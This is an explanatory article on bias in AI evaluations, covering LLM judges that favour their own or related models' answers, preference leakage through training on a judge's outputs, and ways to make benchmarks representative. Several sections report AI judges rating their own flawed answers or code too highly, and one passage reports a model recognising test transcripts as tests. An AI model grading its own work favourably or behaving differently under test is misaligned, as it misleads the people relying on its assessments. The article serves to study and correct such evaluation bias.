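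GPT-4 had the largest self-preference in the study, but the researchers couldn't get its perplexities, so they couldn't test the explanation on it. GPT-4 agreed with voters 94.5% of the time when they preferred its answer and 42.5% when they preferred the other, a difference of 52 points. That difference probably overstates the bias, because even an unbiased judge makes more mistakes on close cases. Voters preferred GPT-4's answer in 1,960 of 2,238 cases, so many of its wins may have been clear and many of its losses close.

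### How much of the preference is correct?

A model judge may favor its own answers because they are better. The strongest model usually writes the best answers, so an accurate judge built on it should often pick its own. Counting all those choices as bias would treat correct choices as errors, and switching to a weaker but unrelated judge could make the ranking worse.

Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, tested this argument on mathematics, multiple-choice and coding problems, where they could check the answers. Eleven models judged their own answers against those of seven other models. The models that solved more problems also judged more accurately, with correlations of 0.71 to 0.90. In mathematics, when Qwen2.5-72B chose its own answer and only one of the two answers was correct, its own was correct 96.6% of the time.

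This is a strong argument against treating self-preference as bias in itself, but the percentage makes strong models look like better judges than they are. Some opponents were very small, so when only one answer was correct, it was usually the strong model's. A strong model could therefore have looked accurate by always voting for itself, without reading either answer.

The cases where a judge's own answer is wrong are more informative. In those cases, Qwen2.5-72B still chose its own answer 86% of the time in mathematics and 73% of the time on the multiple-choice questions. Stronger models generally did this at a higher rate than weaker ones, though they had fewer wrong answers.

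A model can therefore be more biased when it is wrong but less biased overall. Let a be the share of comparisons in which the judge's answer really is better, l the rate at which it votes for itself in those cases, and h the rate at which it votes for itself when its answer is worse. The share of votes it gives itself, minus the share it deserves, is

bias = (1 − a)h − a(1 − l)

Suppose a strong judge has a = 0.8, l = 0.95 and h = 0.8, and a weak one has a = 0.4, l = 0.8 and h = 0.5. The strong judge is more likely than the weak one to vote for its own answer when that answer is worse, but its overall bias is lower, at 0.12 compared with 0.22. This may be why *Beyond the Surface* (2025), which subtracts reference judgements from judges' scores for their own answers, found less bias in larger models.

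Even a model that votes for its own wrong answer may not be showing favouritism. If it got the question wrong, it may be unable to tell which answer is right, whoever wrote them, just as it may repeat its own mistakes in an answer key.

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, controlled for this by replacing the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. They counted only the extra support for the judge's own answer as self-preference. On a set of mathematics problems, Qwen2.5-72B gave its own wrong answers a 54% chance of being the better one and other models' about 34%, so its self-preference was 20 points. This is a rough estimate because it got only 20 of the problems wrong. Llama 3.1 8B gave its own wrong answers slightly less support than other models'.

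Across 37,448 comparisons, the control removed 89.6% of the self-preference that earlier methods had measured. The remaining self-preference was often largest in the bigger models. On multiple-choice questions, it was 23 points for Llama 3.3 70B and 19 for Qwen2.5-72B. The control could also hide a judge's bias toward its own model family. If the substitute answer came from a related model, the subtraction would remove that bias too.

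The effect of reasoning on self-preference is also unclear. Chen and colleagues found that judges voted for their own wrong answers less often when they reasoned before deciding, as one would expect if they had been failing to detect the errors. With the control in place, Roytburg and colleagues found that reasoning had inconsistent effects and seemed to increase self-preference in Qwen models.

### Separating bias from accuracy

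To separate a model judge's bias from its accuracy, researchers need a verdict from another source. A program can check arithmetic or code, but people have to assess something like a wedding speech, and they may disagree or have biases of their own.

In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) tested 12 judges, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on checkable criteria. For IFEval, a judge had to decide whether an answer followed each instruction, such as a ban on commas. For LiveCodeBench, a coding benchmark, it had to decide whether a program would pass each test. The researchers calculated how often each judge marked a failed criterion as passed. They divided this error rate on the judge's own answers by its error rate on unrelated models' answers, so a ratio of 1 means no self-preference.

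On IFEval, 11 of the 12 ratios were above 1, but only two were statistically significant. On LiveCodeBench, most were significantly above 1, and GPT-5's was 20. Because no error rate can exceed 100%, a ratio of 20 means GPT-5 wrongly passed at most 5% of unrelated models' failures.

GPT-5's own failures may also have been harder for it to spot, since it is likely to miss a bug that it already missed when writing the code. Pombal and colleagues report that self-preference remains after they control for difficulty and judge quality, but we can't tell from the ratio of 20 alone whether GPT-5 favours its own code or fails to notice its errors.

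They also tested the judges on medical conversations, where many criteria are subjective. No program could check these verdicts, so they used the majority vote of a panel of judges as the reference. GPT-5 scored itself about 4 points higher than the panel did. Newer models may also favor their own output, since Hong reported that the models Epoch AI tested preferred their own work to better human work.

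### Judging a relative's answers

Human ratings can help to separate family bias from quality. In Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), *Play Favorites*, nine models answered 596 prompts and graded one another's answers. Three trained annotators also rated every answer on qualities such as completeness and helpfulness. In simplified form, the researchers modelled each judge's score as

judge's score = leniency + b × human score + self-bias + family bias + error

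Here b is how closely the judge's scores follow the human ratings. The self-bias term applies only to the judge's own answers, and the family term only to answers from related models. A judge that overrates every model's answers by the same amount therefore doesn't count as biased.

GPT and Claude judges scored related models higher than expected from the human ratings, while Llama and Mistral judges did not. Self-bias was about 0.02 for the judges that had it. Most average scores were between 0.90 and 1, so even this small bias could change whether GPT-4o or Claude 3.5 Sonnet came first.

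The method assumes that, apart from any preference for their own model family, model judges score responses by the same criteria as people. If GPT judges gave more weight to neat formatting than the annotators did, and GPT models produced more of it, the family term would include that difference. Controlling for length barely changed the results, but length is only one feature of style.

*Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) compared different judges' verdicts on the same answers. Four families of open models answered 194 prompts from MT-Bench, AlpacaEval and WildBench. A judge from each family compared every pair of answers in both orders, and no judge graded its own answers. The table shows the share of the available points that each family's answers received, counting a tie as half a point.

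| Family | From its own family's judge | From the other three judges, averaged |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 54.2% | 50.9% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 62.0% | 54.4% |
| Gemma 2 | 54.3% | 45.9% |
| Yi 1.5 | 49.7% | 42.1% |

Across the four families, judges gave models from their own family 3 to 8 percentage points more than the other judges did. The Yi judge gave Yi's answers just under half of the points, while the other judges gave them only 42.1%. The Qwen judge gave Qwen's answers 62.0%, but the other judges also rated Qwen above average, so family bias explains only part of its lead.

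The researchers collected human verdicts on some of the pairs to check whether the judges preferred related models' responses because those responses were better. Accounting for these verdicts did not reduce the family effect, but the human evidence is limited because it comes from two annotators who agreed on only 266 of 400 comparisons.

Familiarity could explain much of the effect. Answers from related models were more predictable to the judge, with a perplexity of about 2, compared with about 4 for answers from other families. When Awuni and colleagues added predictability to their statistical model, the family effect shrank by 61%. This doesn't prove that predictability causes the bias, since predictable answers might also have qualities that a judge has good reason to value.

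The judges also picked a different winner in 55.4% of comparisons when the answers swapped places. The researchers counted these cases as ties. This keeps a preference for the first answer from being mistaken for family bias, but it also discards any family bias in those comparisons. All four families date from 2024, so the size of the effect may differ for current models.

*Feedback Forensics* (2025) provides some evidence on newer models. It compared how Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 rated personality traits in models' answers. On average, each judge gave its own family slightly higher trait ratings than the other judge did, relative to GPT models. The differences were statistically significant for 17 of the 40 traits in Gemini models and 13 in Claude models. A higher trait rating isn't always praise, so this is weaker evidence of favouritism than votes for the better answer would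 be.

### Students of the judge

A model can also become familiar to a judge by training on the judge's outputs. In *WILDCHAT-50M*, Feuer and Hegde (2025) trained copies of a small Llama model (the students) on answers that larger models (the teachers) had written to WildChat prompts. Two of the students picked up their teachers' formatting. On 80 test turns, Qwen2.5-72B used bold text 741 times and its student 808 times, while Llama 3.3 70B used it 406 times and its student 331 times.

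Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, tested whether judges favour such students. (This Li is not the lead author of the Arena-Hard study.) Preference leakage is their term for the bias that arises when the judge is related to the model that generates the training data. They distinguish three relationships: the judge and the generator can be the same model, one can have learned from the other or be built on it, or both can belong to one family.

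In the main experiment, the generator and judge were the same model:

1. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer the same 30,000 prompts.
2. Each set of answers trains a separate copy of a smaller model, either Mistral 7B or Qwen2.5 14B. The copies start without any instruction training, to avoid inheriting another model's style.
3. Two students answer the prompts in Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval.
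4. Both students' teachers compare the answers.

The preference leakage score measures how much better each student does when its own teacher is the judge. For students i and j,

score = ½[(Wᵢ − Aᵢ)/Aᵢ + (Wⱼ − Aⱼ)/Aⱼ]

W is a student's win rate when its own teacher is the judge, and A is its average win rate under the two judges. If each student wins 60% with its own teacher and 40% with the other, each student's average is 50% and the score is 20%.

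| Teachers and judges | Mistral students | Qwen students |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| Llama and Gemini | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| GPT-4o and Llama | −0.1% | 1.7% |

For two evenly matched students, a score of 23.6% means that a student's win rate falls from about 62% when its own teacher judges to 38% when the other teacher does, which is enough to change the winner. The scores near zero for GPT-4o and Llama could mean that neither favours its own student, or that both favour the same style.

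The score doesn't use human verdicts, so it can't show which judge was right. If GPT-4o favored detail and Gemini favored brevity, each might pass that preference on to its student through the training data and then rate the student higher for its style. Even so, an evaluation that used only one of these judges would favor that judge's student.

Li and colleagues then varied the relationship between judge and generator, using the Mistral students of GPT-4o and Gemini.

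| How the judge is related to the generator | Score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| The generator had learned from the judge's answers | 19.3–22.3% |
| Same family and series, such as GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series, such as GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2.8% |

In the second row, one Mistral model was trained on the judge's answers, and another was then trained on the first model's answers. Most of the advantage remained after this extra step. Training on a judge's outputs, even indirectly, therefore helped more than having the same developer as the judge. The lowest score may partly reflect the age of the judges, since older, weaker models may have less consistent preferences.

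The bias grew with the proportion of the generator's answers in the training data, with no clear threshold below which it disappeared. It was much smaller (5.2%) when the generator only chose between pairs of answers and the student learned from those choices.

The judges favored their students' answers even though, when asked directly, they identified those answers no better than chance, with accuracies of 30% to 53%. The answers did contain detectable traces of each teacher, since a small classifier trained on them could tell which of three students had written an answer 82.4% of the time. In a related experiment, another model rewrote the answers to remove one kind of feature at a time. The score for GPT and Gemini fell from 17.5% to 9.0% when style was removed and to 9.8% when formatting was removed. These results are more consistent with judges favoring familiar text than with judges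 recognizing their students' work.

In a separate test, Li and colleagues checked GPT-4's judgments against human verdicts. They selected comparisons in which one answer came from a model trained on OpenAI models' outputs, such as Vicuna or Alpaca. GPT-4's rate of wrongly choosing that model's answer was 17.8 percentage points higher than its rate of wrongly choosing the other answer. Without an unrelated judge for comparison, the test doesn't show that training on OpenAI models' outputs caused the difference.

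The evidence from public leaderboards is weaker. The three Vicuna models ranked an average of 1.33 places higher on AlpacaEval, where GPT-4 was the judge, than on Chatbot Arena. Three versions of one chatbot are too few to show a general effect, and the two leaderboards also used different prompts.

Bias was smallest on questions with definite answers, such as mathematics, and larger on subjective ones. Bias is easier to measure when answers can be checked, but those measurements may understate it in open-ended chat.

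### Prompts without a related judge

These experiments provide much more evidence about judges than about prompts, because they used existing test questions and varied which models answered or graded them. Even *Preference Leakage* studied training answers rather than prompts. All its teacher models answered the same prompts, so its results don't show whether a model has an advantage on questions written by a related model.

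The benchmarks with independent answer keys come closest to testing whether related models share the advantage. Khudov's wine test pointed to an advantage for one model family, Anthropic's, while Kamiński and colleagues found almost none on average in their tool-use benchmark. Both tests include models that wrote some of the questions, so their results mix an advantage for the question-writing model with any advantage for its relatives. To isolate a family effect, a tester would have to leave out the model that wrote the questions and compare its relatives with unrelated models of similar ability.

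In one comparison by Xu and colleagues, Gemini, GPT-4.1 and Claude each wrote and graded a test in Bemba for three open models, including Google's Gemma 3. None of the open models wrote a test, so the comparison can help show whether a related model has an advantage, but not whether that advantage comes from the writing or the grading. Gemma's average rank was 1.13 on the test by Gemini, also a Google model, 1.11 on GPT-4.1's and 1.16 on Claude's. Gemini's test therefore gave Gemma no noticeable advantage, but Gemma was already so close to first place on the other two tests that there was little room for Gemini's to improve its rank.

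Training on a related model's answers may also pass on style more reliably than ability. Feuer and Hegde compared Qwen2.5-72B with Llama 3.3 70B on six benchmarks, then did the same for students trained on each model's answers. The better teacher had the better student only half the time, as expected by chance. A student may therefore write in a style that its teacher scores highly as a judge without sharing the teacher's strengths on a test. But neither teacher had written the benchmarks, and both students had trained on the same WildChat prompts, so the comparison can't show how much a model would gain by training on prompts from the model that later writes its test.

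## How can a test be made more representative and less partial?

A test is more representative when its prompts are closer to what users send, and less partial when no model gains from who wrote the questions or who graded the answers. Few remedies improve both, and some improve one but worsen the other.

### Sampling from logs

The most direct way to match users is to draw prompts at random from a product's recent records. Williams and colleagues did this when they replayed ChatGPT conversations with unreleased models to predict misbehaviour. OpenAI also had a test made of real prompts chosen because earlier models misbehaved on them. When the rate of a type of disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between releases, the random sample predicted the direction of the change 92% of the time, compared with 54% for the chosen prompts. Both sets came from real users, so the selection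 most likely explains the difference.

Random prompts are also harder for a model to recognize as a test. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to identify which transcripts were tests, it labelled at least 98.9% of the transcripts in each group of traditional tests as tests, but only 5.38% of real conversations. The share of replayed conversations it labelled as tests was within a factor of 2.6 of the share for real ones.

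The method has limits even for a company with all the data. For GPT-5.4, only 11 of 20 kinds of misbehaviour were forecast better from the random sample than by assuming no change from the previous model. The method also tends to miss very rare failures, such as one that happens once in 10 million conversations. Williams and colleagues suggest sampling more of the risky conversations and then correcting the estimate for the oversampling.

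### Setting quotas from private summaries

Most testers can't see a company's logs, but they can use published figures on how common each type of request is to set quotas. If 12% of requests ask for a summary, 60 of a test's 500 prompts should too. *SHIP* (2026), a method for summarizing private conversations, checks whether its summaries are good enough for this sort of use by having an AI agent answer questions from the summaries alone, such as what proportion of text-editing requests ask for a condensed version.

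Quotas make a test match users only on what the summaries count. A tester who knows that 12% of users want a summary still has to write the 60 prompts, and may write them far more neatly than users would. A company could instead release synthetic prompts modelled on its logs. *Privacy-Preserving Instructions for Aligning Large Language Models* (2024) tries this with 180,000 prompts from LMSYS-Chat-1M, which it treats as private. It uses differential privacy, which mathematically limits how much any one record can affect the output. It also measures how much the synthetic prompts differ from the real ones. Any company releasing such a set would need to publish that comparison, because outsiders could not make it themselves.

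### Adding a small set of real questions

A product has no logs before it launches, but its future users can still supply questions. After studying the Warsaw chatbot, Kucia and Gawlik recommend collecting 50 to 100 real questions and using a large generated set to check coverage. The generated set can be large because its questions cost almost nothing, whereas the number of real questions depends on how many people respond.

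Even 50 student questions can expose a large gap. None of the generated questions was about the academic calendar, but a random sample of 50 student questions would have had a 98% chance of including at least one. Generating more questions would probably not have helped. A random 165 of the generated questions covered 93% of the subject categories in the full set, and the rest mostly covered more documents.

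A set of 100 questions is too small to separate systems with similar success rates, because a rate near 50% has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points either way. The set mainly helps the tester decide what to change in the larger one.

### Combining simulated users

Simulated users still behave very differently from real ones, but mixing two simulators can narrow the gap if they err in opposite directions. Suppose 40% of real users write tersely, while one simulator does so 10% of the time and another 70%. Choosing between them with equal probability for each conversation gives 40%. If both simulators wrote tersely 10% of the time, the mix would also be terse 10% of the time.

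Mehri and colleagues found that combining two user simulators can make them more or less like real users. On writing tasks, the Jensen–Shannon divergence from real users (lower is closer) was 0.466 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 0.411 for UserLM-8b and 0.401 for the two together, a small gain over UserLM-8b alone. On coding tasks, Gemma 4 31B scored 0.297 alone but 0.346 when paired with Claude Haiku 4.5, which behaves similarly. A tester needs real conversations to find out which simulators complement each other.

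### Reweighting an existing test

A tester who knows the mix of requests users make can also keep the old prompts and change how much each one counts. The weight for each kind of request is its share of users' requests divided by its share of the test. If a test of 500 prompts is 80% coding and 20% advice, but users' requests are 20% coding and 80% advice, each coding prompt gets a weight of 0.2/0.8 = 0.25 and each advice prompt gets a weight of 0.8/0.2 = 4.

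The score now has the right mix but depends heavily on 100 advice prompts. The effective sample size shows how much information remains:

effective size = (Σw)² / Σw²

The weights of the 400 coding prompts and 100 advice prompts add up to 500, and the squares of those weights add up to 400 × 0.0625 + 100 × 16 = 1,625. The effective size is 500²/1,625, or about 154. If scores vary equally within both kinds of prompt, the weighted score is roughly as precise as one from 154 prompts in the right mix. Its margin of error is 1.8 times as wide as it would be with 500 prompts in that mix.

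| Test | Weights for coding and advice | Effective size |
|---|---|---|
| 400 coding, 100 advice | 0.25 and 4 | 154 |
| 400 coding, 400 advice | 0.4 and 1.6 | 588 |
| 100 coding, 400 advice | 1 and 1 | 500 |

Adding 300 advice prompts raises the effective size from 154 to 588. A test with the old proportions would need about 1,900 prompts in total to reach the same effective size. *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* (2026), which applies the formula to 120 weighted comparisons of models, treats an effective size below half the actual size as a warning sign. Five of its comparisons fell below that level, as does the first test in the table, whose effective size is 31% of its actual size.

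Prompts can also be weighted by properties other than their broad category. *Importance Sampling is All You Need* (2025) predicts a model's score on a new coding benchmark by reweighting its results on an old one. It trains a separate model on each benchmark's prompts to estimate how probable a given prompt is in that benchmark, then uses the ratio of the two probabilities as the prompt's weight. Truong and colleagues reweighted by difficulty because their rewriting step had discarded some kinds of prompts more often than others.

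Weighting scores cannot make up for a kind of request that is missing from the test. If none of the test's 500 prompts is a request for advice, there is no advice score to weight, so the tester has to collect new prompts.

### Pooling several question writers

The most thorough remedy for generator bias comes from Yuan and colleagues, whose method, Silencer, has several models write one test together:

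1. Each model proposes topics and other properties for the questions. Every model then sees all the proposals, merges them into its own list and writes questions from that.
2. A randomly chosen model from the group rewords each question.
3. All the models answer each question, and its writer reconsiders the answer key in light of their answers.
4. The method combines the models' tests, taking more questions from those whose results agree with the combined test. It recalculates these weights until they settle.

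Averaged across three subjects and two ways of generating questions, bias fell from 0.113 to about 0.01, and correlation with scores on human-written benchmarks rose from 0.655 to 0.833. The table shows what each step contributed in mathematics with the main generation method.

| Version of the test | Bias | Correlation with human-written test |
|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 0.121 | 0.79 |
| Shared topics only | 0.118 | 0.79 |
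| Rewording only | 0.107 | 0.80 |
| Answer checking only | 0.111 | 0.83 |
| All three | 0.100 | 0.84 |
| All three, tests combined equally | 0.022 | 0.92 |
| All three, tests combined by weight | 0.014 | 0.94 |

Wrong answer keys were the largest source of bias, but checking the answers removed little of it. The writer of each question still made the final decision on its answer, and the share of correct answers rose only from 87.7% to 89.2%.

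Combining tests written by different models produced most of the reduction in bias, and simple dilution can explain this. When seven models each write a seventh of the questions, a bias of 0.100 on one model's questions would shrink to about 0.014 overall. With three models, it would shrink to about 0.033. Yuan and colleagues measured a bias of 0.008 with seven models and 0.031 with three when they combined the tests equally. A tester on a tight budget could therefore get most of the benefit from pooling questions alone. The full method uses about 30% more tokens.

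Having several models write the questions spreads the advantage among them but doesn't remove it. A new model that wrote none of the questions still competes against models that each have a small advantage. The weighting also rewards agreement, so a good test could lose influence if the other writers shared a mistake. Yuan and colleagues tried the method only on questions with definite answers, where models can check one another's answer keys.

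### Choosing more varied questions

Xu and colleagues tried to reduce generator bias by choosing the most varied texts a model had written. They took three sets of 50 from each model's 200 texts in Aymara and Bemba: those that shared the fewest character sequences with the model's other texts, those that shared the most, and a random selection. An independent program scored the translations. A negative figure means that the model ranked better on its own texts than on other models' texts.

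| Texts | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-4.1 | Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most alike | −0.240 | −0.296 | −0.205 |
| Random | −0.207 | −0.240 | −0.053 |
| Most varied | −0.170 | −0.195 | 0.045 |

Xu and colleagues say that choosing varied texts instead of random ones reduces bias most for Gemini and GPT-4.1, but their figures show the largest change for Claude. For Gemini and GPT-4.1, it removed less than a fifth of the bias. When the models also judged the translations, choosing varied texts made no significant difference for GPT-4.1. The method is simple, but the tester has to generate about four times as many texts as the test will use.

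Having another model paraphrase the texts might remove more of the writer's habits, but Xu and colleagues warn that it could also add the paraphraser's own habits.

### Using judges from other families

A tester can exclude judges from the same company as the model being scored. In *CoEval*, Apartsin and Aperstein (2026) have a pool of models write questions, answer them and judge the answers. Excluding same-company judges changed no ranking they checked and moved scores by at most 0.016. But they compared three models of quite different ability, and a shift that small could matter between models with close scores. Excluding these judges also does nothing about generator bias.

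The choice of judges can greatly affect the results. Awuni and colleagues found that changing the make-up of a panel balanced across model families altered 18.5% of pairwise results. The average family advantage, 6.7 percentage points, was larger than eight of the nine gaps between adjacent models in one version of AlpacaEval's top ten.

To measure how much a judge favours its own model family, a tester should compare different judges' verdicts on the same family's answers, as Awuni and colleagues did. Comparing one judge's verdicts across families instead made the Qwen judge look biased by 16 points and the Yi judge unbiased, although both favoured their own family equally.

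Adding more judges helps less than it seems. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The correct answer was the majority view of 100 people. If the errors of k judges have an average correlation of φ, the panel is worth

k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

independent votes. The average correlation was 0.391, so the nine judges were worth 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2 votes. With that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth less than 2.6. The panel was right 72.0% of the time, and its best member 71.8%. These questions gave no judge a relative to favour, so the result shows that a mixed panel may add little accuracy. It may still dilute family bias.

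Giving more weight to judges that agree with the rest can partly protect a panel from bad judges. Apartsin and Aperstein added six judges that gave random scores to a panel of four, and the weighting still worked because the random judges didn't agree with anyone. When they instead added five judges that all made the same error, those five became the majority and the ranking reversed.

### Using people and answer keys

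An answer key from an independent program or official source removes the judge, and with it judge self-preference. For open-ended answers, a tester can have people grade a small sample and use it to correct a model judge. *Uncertainty Quantification and Data Efficiency in AI* (2025) describes the general method, prediction-powered inference. In its simplest form,

corrected score = judge's average on all answers + (people's average − judge's average on the shared sample)

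Suppose a judge gives a model's 5,000 answers an average score of 0.72. On a random 200 of them, the judge's average is 0.74 and people's is 0.66, so the judge overrates the sample by 0.08. The corrected score is 0.72 − 0.08 = 0.64. The tester has to calculate this correction separately for each model, because a judge may overrate one more than another. Spiliopoulou and colleagues similarly suggest using independent scores to estimate a judge's self-bias and family bias, then subtracting them, separately for each quality, such as conciseness.

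The correction assumes that the 200 answers are typical of the 5,000, but not that the 5,000 prompts are typical of users' prompts. A tester could therefore remove all of a judge's bias and still have an unrepresentative test.

### Where the two aims conflict

Combining questions from several models may cancel out the models' individual advantages and still leave the test unlike what users ask. If seven models all write long, tidy questions, the pooled questions will be long and tidy too. Silencer made the models' question sets more alike through shared topics and rewording, but Yuan and colleagues compared the results with human-written benchmarks, not with what users ask.

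WildBench takes its prompts from real users, but a single OpenAI model grades the answers. Better sampling of prompts would not remove any bias that model has toward related models.

Some remedies for partiality actively make a test less representative:

- Answer keys work only for questions with definite answers, which excludes requests such as drafting a condolence letter.
- Rewording prompts hides the writer's style, but would also remove the typos and missing details from users' prompts.
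- Xu and colleagues advise writing tests in languages that models know well, where bias is smaller. This leaves out people who use other languages.
- Putting all the answers into one style reduced self-preference in *Beyond the Surface*, but it also hides differences in style that users might care about.

Weighting questions by how well they separate models can make a ranking more accurate but the test less representative. When Apartsin and Aperstein did this, the correlation between their ranking of 13 models and the true ranking rose from 0.88 to 0.94. But nearly half the questions got almost no weight because the models did about equally well on them. If most users ask questions like those, the weighted score no longer reflects how well the models work for them.

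A tester can largely avoid unrepresentative prompts and biased grading by addressing them separately. The main score can come from real prompts, mixed in the same proportions as users send them. Judges unrelated to the models being tested can grade the answers, and a human-graded sample can be used to correct the score. Generated questions and questions with answer keys can be scored separately.

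### Privacy, contamination and age

People who let a company train on their messages have not agreed to have them published. Williams and colleagues removed identifying details automatically and reported only totals. Publishing the prompts would be riskier, since a message about a dispute in a small village can identify its writer even if it contains no names. A company can instead run outsiders' tests on its own systems, but then the outsiders can't inspect the prompts.

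Published prompts can also end up in training data. Apartsin and Aperstein trained a tiny model to memorize 200 public science questions. It scored 100% on them, while GPT-4o mini scored 84.5%. On 100 new questions, the tiny model scored 74% and GPT-4o mini scored 81%. Generating fresh questions avoids this problem, which is one reason to use such questions alongside a public log. Test makers can also publish part of a set of real prompts and keep the rest secret.

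Even a secret test set goes out of date. Williams and colleagues found that the rates of many kinds of misbehaviour varied more while a single model was in use in ChatGPT than from one model to the next, though changes to the models' standing instructions may explain part of this. They suggest sampling the most recent traffic, but note that a longer period covers seasonal uses better. Replacing the prompts makes new scores hard to compare with old ones, so a tester should run some of the same models on both the old and new sets.

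### What a benchmark should disclose

Bean and colleagues recommend that benchmark makers complete a checklist about the design of their test and publish it as an appendix, with a reason for every item skipped. *Whose Data, Whose Benchmark?* (2026), which audited the documentation of 16 evaluation resources, offers a template that concentrates on users. A disclosure that covers both representativeness and partiality would include:

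- **Source of the prompts:** who wrote them, when, for what purpose and with what consent. The template also asks whether the makers observed the source users directly, inferred who they were or don't know.
- **Target population:** whose requests the test is meant to represent, and in what setting. *EvalSafetyGap* adds the decision that the score is meant to support.
- **Filters:** every rule for removing or rewriting prompts, in order, with the number left after each step and the mix of requests before and after.
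- **Generator:** which models wrote or reworded the questions, which wrote the answer key, and how many questions came from each.
- **Judge:** the exact model and its instructions, any link to the tested models, and how often it agreed with people.
- **Results by kind of request:** each model's score and the number of prompts for every kind, so that readers can apply their own weights. An office that mostly writes letters could then work out which model suits it, even if the headline score is mostly about code.
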